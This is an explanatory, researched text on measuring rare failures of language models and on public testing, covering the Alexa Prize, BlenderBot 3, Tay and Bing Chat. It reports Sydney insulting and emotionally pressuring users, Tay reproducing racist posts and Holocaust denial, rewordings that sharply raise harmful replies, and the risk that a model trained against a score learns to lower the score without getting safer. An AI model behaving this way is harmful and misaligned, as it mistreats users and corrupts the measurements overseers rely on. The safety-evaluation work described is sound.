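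Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common such cases are. They gave 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Grading errors may account for part of this rise, since an automatic judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag about 63 per cent of requests at least once.

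Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. They then rely on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with record values such as the highest flood in a century. It shows that the highest values of many different random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the pattern called Gumbel, for which the upper end forms a straight line. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

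log S = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to rarer queries.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the top 1 per cent of queries reaches an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the top 0.1 per cent reaches 0.01. The score rises by about 0.405 between them, so the forecast adds the same amount for every further tenfold increase in rarity.

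| Share of queries | p | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 0.046 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query would cause a failure in about one of every hundred replies, and the tester could easily miss it. Among 100,000 queries, the worst would fail in about one of every eight replies.

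### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects, all seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions (before training as assistants), all from 2024. In most experiments, the researchers saved computation by measuring the probability of one harmful sentence they had written in advance.

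When the team used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were. For comparison, the researchers also tried what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. It underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure developers.

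The forecasts still had large errors, averaging a factor of about 50 for the straight line and 250 for the bell curve. If 72 per cent of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average difference between the forecast and the true probability was below 0.02.

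In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. This test is closer to what a developer wants to know. The forecasts were also more accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and 75 per cent of the time they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

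The straight line's advantage over the bell curve was less clear in a third experiment, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. A developer most needs a forecast when no instructions in the test set have made the model favour the bad option, and in those cases the average error was 0.14 for the straight line and 0.18 for the bell curve.

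### A later test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and that the dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and tested eleven open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not reliably easier to forecast.

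This was a harsh test because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the sample. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts and five other measures, including reply length and toxicity, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five. Straight-line forecasts can evidently be too high or too low, and a developer cannot tell in advance which.

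Schwarzer and Niekum identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The scores must continue along a straight line well beyond the test, and the test must include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures after release. In their example, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred. If these prompts have nothing in common with the rest, no calculation based on the rest can predict them.

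They propose training the model until its worst scores fall on a line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to lower it without becoming safer.

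### Making rare failures more frequent in tests

Another approach is to produce failures deliberately and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls ordinary sampling infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, collect replies from the altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would usually find no failures in a sample that size. The method needs access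 to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems.

They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly affect the probability of a harmful reply. One rewording raised Llama's estimated probability from about one in eight million to 28 per cent. A tester who tries only one phrasing may therefore badly misjudge the risk of a request.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst case among held-back queries, with good results. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test set and the held-back set, so nearly every held-back query was a rewording of one in the test set. The held-back set was also only a little over twice as large as the test set, and they did not use the straight-line forecast.

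A tester can also concentrate on inputs that are likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that, in mathematics problems whose details can be varied, a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors. Sampling mostly from that set, and correcting for the oversampling, gave precise estimates of error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those an enormous one, the probability of an enormous reply is one in a thousand. The tester searches near the prompts that passed each stage, so there is no need to sample the whole range at once.

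### Assumptions that fail in real use

All these numbers depend on which prompts the tester starts from. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs by turning random numbers into strings of words, and they warn that the resulting probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a failure will occur in real use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Zhao uses GPT-4o's scores on two reading tests, 90.9 and 55.2 per cent, to show how much the mix of questions can matter. Average accuracy is about 87 per cent if nine questions in ten resemble those in the first test, but about 59 per cent if nine in ten resemble those in the second.

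Data from a beta test can bring the test queries closer to real ones, but Jones and colleagues note that it cannot correct for later changes in what people send. The researchers' simulated attackers never adjusted to the model's replies, whereas a real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. Once someone posts a successful attack online, a query that was one in a million last week may be one in a thousand today. Developers can check forecasts against real traffic, as OpenAI has done with Deployment Simulation, though Eshra and colleagues point out that this method also loses precision when failures are rare enough.

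The method also assumes that the grader recognises failures. Zhao cites an experiment in which people overlooked some of the models' wrong answers, particularly to difficult questions. False alarms are just as troublesome when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a real failure, and an automatic grader wrongly flags one in a thousand. A million conversations then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure, and somebody has to read all the flagged conversations to find it. False alarms can also distort the straight-line forecast, because it depends entirely on the ten highest scores.

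Nearly all of these experiments also score the reply to a single message. A failure that develops over 30 turns has no single query whose elicitation probability a tester could measure this way. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to longer conversations with a simulated user, but differences between the simulated user and real people would then distort the estimate.

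## The Alexa Prize and BlenderBot 3: research chatbots rated by the public

Forecasts from test queries depend on the queries being realistic, and one way to get realistic queries is to keep a large group of real users permanently available. An early plan for this came from Robin Labs, which made the Android voice assistant Robin. In *Towards Turing Test 2.0*, Eckstein proposed replacing a fixed test set with the assistant's own users. The proposal is undated, but the newest work it cites is from May 2016. Robin had about 2 million downloads, and nearly 40 per cent of its interactions were miscellaneous chat. Eckstein planned to pick some of the chatting users at random and covertly switch them to chatbots that researchers had submitted.

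He rejected conversation length as a measure of engagement, because confusion also makes conversations longer. In his scheme each reply earns 1 point by default. It gets −2 if the user's words suggest that the chatbot has misunderstood, and −1 if they are merely hostile. In one real conversation that he scored, a user kept trying to correct a name that the assistant had misheard. Six of the ten replies earned 1 point, three got −2 and one got −1:

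6 × 1 + 3 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) = −1

Another user traded insults with the assistant for 27 replies, and the conversation's total score was −5. This user said "right" twice in a row, which the scheme treated as a repeated request and therefore as a sign of confusion. The user may have been agreeing, and may have kept the exchange going that long because they enjoyed it. Behaviour is easy to collect but often ambiguous, which is a reason to ask people directly what they thought.

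### How Alexa customers reached a university's chatbot

Amazon did this on a much larger scale. In September 2016 it announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million contest in which university teams built chatbots, called socialbots, for users of its voice assistant Alexa. The goal was a socialbot that could converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5.

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first round. Amazon employees tried the socialbots first, in what the company called an internal beta, though the traditional name is an alpha test. Amazon launched them publicly on 8 May 2017. A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" heard a short message explaining that universities were building the socialbots, and then got one of 15 at random. Unlike Robin Labs, Amazon told people about the test, but it did not tell them which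 team's socialbot they were talking to.

Customers could end a conversation whenever they liked. Alexa then asked them to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again, and invited spoken comments. Amazon had planned to accept only whole numbers, but added fractions because many people gave answers like "three and a half". The teams received the ratings and comments daily. By November, customers had spent more than 40,000 hours talking to the socialbots.

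Amazon also tried to limit customers' exposure to poor or offensive conversations. Outside the semifinals, it sent more people to the socialbots with better ratings. If its monitoring system detected an offensive reply, Amazon took the socialbot offline for at least six hours while the team fixed the problem. Ram and colleagues say such incidents were infrequent, but give no figure.

### Five qualities and how well they matched the ratings

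A team cannot tell from a star rating what to fix. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) therefore measured five qualities of each socialbot and compared them with customers' ratings.

| Quality | How Amazon measured it | Correlation with customers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Average rating from more than 2,000 recruited users who judged engagement | 0.93 |
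| Engagement | Median length of conversation | 0.81 |
| Coherence | Share of replies that annotators found incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate | −0.88 |
| Depth | Average number of consecutive turns on one subject | 0.73 |
| Coverage | Spread of conversations across subjects | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| Diversity | Number of different topical keywords | 0.07 (could be chance) |

The coverage measure uses entropy, which is higher when conversations are more evenly spread. If pᵢ is the share of a socialbot's conversations on subject i, the entropy is

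H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A socialbot that discussed only sport would have an entropy of 0, while one whose conversations covered all 26 of Amazon's subjects equally would have an entropy of log₂ 26, or about 4.7. Amazon divided the average entropy by its standard deviation to favour socialbots with consistently broad coverage.

Ratings were closely related to coherence and engagement but only weakly related to coverage or diversity. Customers may not have cared about breadth, but most of them also had no way to judge it, since someone who talks about basketball for three minutes cannot know that the same socialbot is bad at discussing politics. A socialbot may therefore receive many good ratings despite being weak in a subject that few people raise.

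Venkatesh and colleagues also combined ten measures into a single score, giving a socialbot one point for each measure on which it was statistically close to the two socialbots that customers rated highest. The researchers call the score's correlation of 0.66 with customers' ratings strong, but two of the ten points came from those same ratings, and conversation length alone had a higher correlation. The score may have helped teams see their weaknesses, but it is not a convincing replacement for the ratings.

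### What a rating at the end of a chat can reveal

The individual ratings were very noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars. If people had chosen a whole number of stars at random, it would have been about 1.4. Some of the spread came from real differences between socialbots and between conversations, but Venkatesh and colleagues also found low agreement between users. One person might give a socialbot five stars for being funny, while another might mark it down for knowing too little.

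Averaging removes much of this noise. If each of two socialbots has n independent ratings, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

1.5 × √(2/n)

Each socialbot needs about 1,800 ratings for a difference of 0.1 stars between two socialbots' averages to be twice its standard error. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of ratings, so it could rank the socialbots fairly precisely. A test with 100 ratings per socialbot could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 stars or more.

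However, averaging cannot explain a single rating. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict the user's rating from features such as the words spoken, the length of the conversation and the response time. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at only 0.35. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), a thesis on an Alexa Prize entry, points out that a rating does not apply equally to every part of a conversation. Two stars might mean that the whole chat was dull, or that one reply near the end was insulting.

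Ratings also depend on the question users are asked. Customers gave an average of 3 stars when Alexa asked about speaking with the socialbot again, whereas recruited users gave 2.4 when judging engagement. Neither question was about accuracy, and a user who believed a false answer would have had no reason to give the socialbot a lower rating. In five smaller studies, people often gave several socialbots the same score despite having a clear order of preference. Pairwise voting, in which users choose the better of two replies, can record such preferences.

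Ratings were also optional. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) notes that only some users gave them. If users who gave up in annoyance were less likely to leave a rating, the averages were too high.

The second round, in 2018, had eight teams and more than 60,000 hours of conversation. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average rating reached 3.61, up 14 per cent since the round began. The median conversation nearly doubled in length, but only to 2 minutes 18 seconds, about a ninth of the goal. The universities were not responsible for all of the improvement in ratings since 2017, because Amazon had meanwhile cut the error rate of its speech recognition by a quarter, and customers probably blamed the socialbot when Alexa misheard them.

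### BlenderBot 3 and its feedback buttons

Collecting ratings on single replies avoids some of these problems. Meta did this with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that could search the internet and remember facts about the user. The company released it on a public website for adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that paid testers may not share the interests of ordinary users, and that deploying a chatbot publicly avoids this problem.

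Each message had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A user who pressed thumbs down chose a reason from a menu: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. A safety filter checked both sides of the conversation and changed the subject if it detected anything offensive.

The filter did not catch everything. On 8 August, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that the chatbot had also claimed Donald Trump was still in office.

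Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied the same day in a note added to the company's announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the offensive replies "painful" but said that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11 per cent of 260,000 messages (about 290) as inappropriate. That rate is low, but it does not measure how bad the messages were, and a few antisemitic replies were enough to make the news.

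Meta had also required users to agree not to deliberately provoke offensive replies. This may have protected some people, but it discouraged the kind of testing that finds such failures. Many users ignored the rule.

### How many bad replies users reported

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) later analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had reacted to fewer than 5 per cent of the chatbot's messages. Meta then paid people to judge samples of the messages. Three people judged each one, and the majority decided.

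| User's reaction | Number of messages | Share that paid judges called good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Flagged as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Flagged as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Flagged for another reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

A thumbs up added little information, since the judges approved of most messages anyway. A thumbs down was more informative, but the judges still called about half of the disliked messages good. Shuster and colleagues had earlier reported that paid judges agreed with 79 per cent of dislikes, but they counted the judges as agreeing if even one of three disliked the message. That figure also came from a smaller version of the chatbot, so the two results are not directly comparable.

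The more serious problem was that users left most inappropriate messages unreported. They flagged 0.1 per cent of messages as inappropriate, whereas the paid judges found 1.1 per cent. At the judges' rate, about 30,000 of the 2.76 million messages would have been inappropriate. Users flagged 2,272, and the judges considered only about 1,230 of those bad for any reason. On these figures, users flagged at most about 4 per cent of the inappropriate messages. A developer who used the flags to measure the failure rate would have underestimated it by a factor of ten or more.

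Users may leave messages unrated out of indifference, but also because rating interrupts the conversation. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use the chatbot and interviewed them afterwards. Most said they were willing to help the research by giving feedback, but they had to break off the conversation to rate a message. One participant explained, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." A rating at the end avoids this interruption, but it locates problems less precisely than ratings of individual messages.

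The conversations were useful even when users hadn't pressed a button. Xu and colleagues tested the safety filter on four fixed datasets and on conversations from the website. They used a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe messages the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The filter scored between 80 and 94 on the fixed datasets but only 51 on the real conversations. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the filter had been running on the website, so any offensive replies in the data were ones it had already missed. But Meta needed to find those failures. Retraining the filter on the new data raised its score on real conversations to 98. Retraining also lowered its score on one fixed dataset, made up of deliberately difficult messages, from 86 to 79, which Meta could detect only because it still had the old test.

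### Telling helpful testers from trolls

A chatbot trained on public feedback may also learn from people who want to spoil it, as Microsoft found with Tay in 2016. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the BlenderBot 3 conversations as adversarial, meaning that the safety filter had flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages in each. The judges found 23 per cent of the users' messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 2.4 per cent of the chatbot's.

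In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to filter out bad data. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and used the labels to train a classifier. With only honest users, the classifier was wrong 4 per cent of the time. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, the error rate rose to 31 per cent.

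To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained classifiers on part of the data and compared their predictions with users' labels on the rest. Discarding every label that disagreed with the prediction reduced the error rate to 19 per cent. Also discarding everything from users who disagreed too often reduced it to 12 per cent. Knowing exactly which labels were wrong would have reduced it to 8 per cent.

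A gentler method takes the user's record into account without necessarily excluding the user. It gives each label a trust score:

trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. For example, suppose two users each give a label with an f of 0.6, and α is 0.5. If the first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second's average 0.2, the trust scores are 0.75 and 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the method keeps the first user's label and discards the second's. The method's error rate was 15 per cent. On 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users, a version of it also identified poor messages better than judging each message separately.

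None of the methods helped against "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly offensive messages and label them all safe. Most raised the error rate from 21 per cent to between 28 and 38. The filters also discarded some honest labels, so most slightly increased the error rate when there were no trolls. Losing honest labels is a particular danger in testing, because a user who keeps reporting a failure that the classifier cannot recognise will look like a troll.

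Filtering out unreliable users made much less difference to BlenderBot 3's real feedback. A classifier trained on 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users agreed with paid judges 80.7 per cent of the time, and removing suspect users raised this only to 82.0 per cent. Much of the feedback in adversarial conversations seems to have been sincere, so people who insult a chatbot may still rate it honestly. A classifier trained on about 23,000 paid judgements reached 88.8 per cent, though the test somewhat favoured it because paid judges also supplied the correct answers.

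The scarcity of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was a larger obstacle than trolls. In experiments with a small version of BlenderBot 3, training directly on these ratings raised the share of replies that an automatic evaluator rated good from 83.3 to 85.1 per cent. Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to label all the other replies before training the chatbot, which raised the share to 89.5 per cent. Adding paid judgements and existing safety data to the classifier's training brought it to 90.4 per cent, though the automatic evaluator was that same classifier. Human evaluators tested the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, and rated 94.4 per cent of its replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original.

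## Tay and Bing Chat: failures found in the first days after release

People who tried the Alexa Prize socialbots or BlenderBot 3 knew they were talking to a research project. Microsoft released two chatbots to a wider public, Tay in 2016 and Bing Chat in 2023. It had tested both beforehand, but within days of each release users found failures that embarrassed the company.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and some other messaging services on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the slang of an American teenager and was meant for people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft told people that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. The company said in a statement, carried in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, that Tay was as much a social and cultural experiment as a technical one.

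Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft described the preparations for Tay in a public apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. The company had built in filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the chatbot. Microsoft also had experience with Xiaoice, a similar chatbot in China, which had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident.

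Within hours of Tay's release, some Twitter users had it posting racist and sexist messages. Often they told it to repeat what they had written, but not always. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online* (2016), thought Tay had probably just reflected what people told it, and rejected the popular explanation that it had learned to be racist. If he was right, a tester could have found much of the problem in a minute by asking Tay to repeat an insult.

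Microsoft suspended Tay after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts, an average of about 100 a minute, which was too fast for staff to read them all. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes Azeem Azhar, an AI expert, who said that Microsoft could have blocked certain words, narrowed the range of replies, or had people moderate Tay for the first few days and accepted slower responses.

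Ingram reported that Microsoft had apparently not filtered racist terms. The company had prepared for some sensitive subjects, though, and Tay gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. The filters therefore had the same weakness as a fixed test set, because they covered only what Microsoft had anticipated. Lee admitted that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. It was not hard to foresee, since a year earlier, as Ingram recalls, the website Gawker had got a Coca-Cola bot to post passages from *Mein Kampf*.

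Lee concluded that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so they have to improve such systems with many people, often in public. He added that they should do this cautiously and without offending anyone. Avoiding offense is difficult when the purpose of a test is to find out what goes wrong. Tay posted a sexual insult about Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had already suffered a great deal of online abuse and had not volunteered to test the chatbot.

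Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes it posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft then took it offline again.

### The trials of Sydney

Microsoft prepared much more thoroughly for Bing Chat, which combined its search engine with OpenAI's GPT-4. *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023) describes how the company and OpenAI began red-teaming the model without extra safeguards in late summer 2022, to see what harm it could do. Experts then attacked the Bing version over many rounds, while other testers looked for faults without trying to provoke them.

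Microsoft also simulated conversations. Its experts wrote templates for exchanges that might lead to harmful replies, and a program used these templates to play the user. GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations according to guidelines, which the team revised until the labels largely agreed with human labels.

The public had already been testing earlier versions. Microsoft confirmed that it began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) places the public tests in 2021, in a small number of countries.

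On 23 November 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the company's chatbot had become rude. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the rudeness began when Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) quotes its answer when asked how to give feedback: "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Mollman could not confirm the messages were authentic, but they closely resemble what other users encountered the following February.

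*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a complaint from another user, who wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether this was a Bing issue. After the launch, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

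The Star, however, reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to correct such replies. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless different people in the company knew different things. Either way, the trial had produced a useful bug report, but the person who received it could not interpret it. Parakhin's year without complaints would have been weak evidence anyway, because users leave most bad replies unreported, as they did with BlenderBot 3.

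### The first week of Bing Chat

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. GeekWire noted that the company presented the preview from the start as a way to go beyond its internal testing and collect feedback. Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI, said the company released it incrementally to learn from early users.

Soon after its release, Bing Chat told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It told another journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry" when it learned their profession, according to Prakash (2023), *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*.

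Microsoft reported on the first seven days of testing in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Testers in more than 169 countries had taken part, and 71 per cent of ratings on the AI's answers were a thumbs up. However, in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested two causes: a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that the unintended tone took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not encounter it.

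Some failures needed little prompting. Willison describes a user who asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, then contradicted itself by confirming that the current date was 12 February 2023. The user had asked ordinary questions, so long sessions do not explain everything that Microsoft's testers missed.

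### Why short, polite sessions missed the fault

At each turn, Bing sent the model the user's new message together with the recent conversation, some standing instructions and search results. A hostile reply therefore became part of the input for the next one. If the user answered angrily, a model that copies tone would have two hostile messages to copy. A polite tester who asks about restaurants, checks the links and closes the window never starts this process. Laban and colleagues later found a related problem in ordinary tasks, where models relied too much on their own earlier attempts.

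Microsoft's figures suggest that the people who held very long conversations were an unusual group. A spokesperson told Prakash that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* put the share with 50 or more at about 1 per cent. Suppose people had stopped at a constant rate. There are 14 steps from the first message to the fifteenth and 49 to the fiftieth, so if a tenth of conversations reached 15 messages, the share reaching 50 would be

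0.1^(49/14) ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 per cent. The actual share was about 30 times as large. Most people left once they had an answer, but a few kept going, and the first week included some two-hour sessions.

A test that includes such people does not have to be very large. If, for example, one in ten conversations with 50 or more messages turned hostile, this would happen in 0.1 per cent of all conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 real conversations would have a 63 per cent chance of containing a case. A thousand five-turn sessions would contain none, and the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the rate of hostile conversations, but that bound would apply only to short ones.

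Average ratings would not have revealed the fault either, because a few very bad conversations barely change an average that comes mostly from short searches. The simulated conversations could in principle have run longer, but they followed templates for harms that experts had already thought of, which probably did not include a chatbot declaring its love for a married journalist.

### Limits on conversation length

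Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting each session to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start again. Many objected, and four days later the company began to relax the limits. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, and that it was testing in the open to find them.

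| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (launch) | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| Before mid-March | 10, then 15 | 120, then 150 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The intermediate steps come from Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023), and the last step comes from Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

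A limit of five turns prevents a fault that appears after fifteen, but it doesn't repair the fault. It also stops the developer from seeing whether a repair has worked, because nobody can reach the conditions that caused the fault. When Microsoft raised the limit in steps, it regained some of that evidence while keeping the risk smaller than at launch. This was in effect a staged rollout of conversation length, which Microsoft could have done from the first day.

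The limits also affected the usage figures. After a month, Mehdi's *The New Bing and Edge – Progress from First Month* reported more than 45 million chats and an average of about three per session. Since most of that month's sessions were limited to a handful of turns, the average is a poor measure of how long people would have talked if Microsoft had let them. By early May, the company had moved Bing Chat to an open preview and dropped the waiting list.

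### The case for iterative deployment

Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, wrote in *Building the New Bing* that his team had learned more from real users in two weeks than from several months in the lab. OpenAI has made this idea a policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to prepare the next.

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT free of charge on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" to collect feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. In the announcement, the company listed known faults, such as convincing but false answers, and hoped to learn of others, especially harmful replies that people might get without trying to provoke them. Users could report bad replies within ChatGPT and enter a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit for OpenAI's services.

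The first of three arguments for the policy is that researchers in a laboratory cannot foresee everything people will do with an open-domain system. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using a search engine's chatbot for social entertainment, the kind of use that led to long sessions. After Roose's conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

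A second argument is that it is better to find faults while systems are still weak. OpenAI made this argument in a 2025 statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, the faults of today's system are a reasonable guide to those of the next, and developers can practise handling them before mistakes do more harm. These lessons may not apply if a new system differs sharply from its predecessor.

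According to the same statement, gradual release gives society time to adapt. Schools, employers and governments can respond more sensibly to a chatbot they have used than to one they have only heard about. This benefit would remain even if user feedback were too poor for the developer to learn from.

These arguments don't determine how quickly to release a system, so people who accept iterative deployment can still disagree about whether a particular launch was reckless. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. The 2025 statement treats that decision as excessive caution. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment and that many safety experts had welcomed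 it, given what people knew at the time.

### Objections

The complaints about Sydney weaken Scott's claim that only an open release could have revealed the fault. Although they did not come from a laboratory, they came from a small trial months before the worldwide preview. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that they already concerned long conversations. Even if the trial used earlier models and Microsoft could not be certain that the new one had the same fault, it could have checked by giving the new model a long, unfriendly conversation like the one on its forum.

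The February release mostly brought more attention to Bing Chat's behaviour. Microsoft limited conversations within days of Roose's article, whereas an earlier report of similar behaviour had led to a puzzled reply from customer service. A larger release produces more reports and makes them harder to ignore, but a developer who reads the reports from a small trial can get much of the benefit with far less risk to the public.

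Matsakis points out that Microsoft did not at first reveal the Indian trial or what it had found there. If one argument for early release is that society learns from it, a company that keeps its findings private provides only some of the promised benefit.

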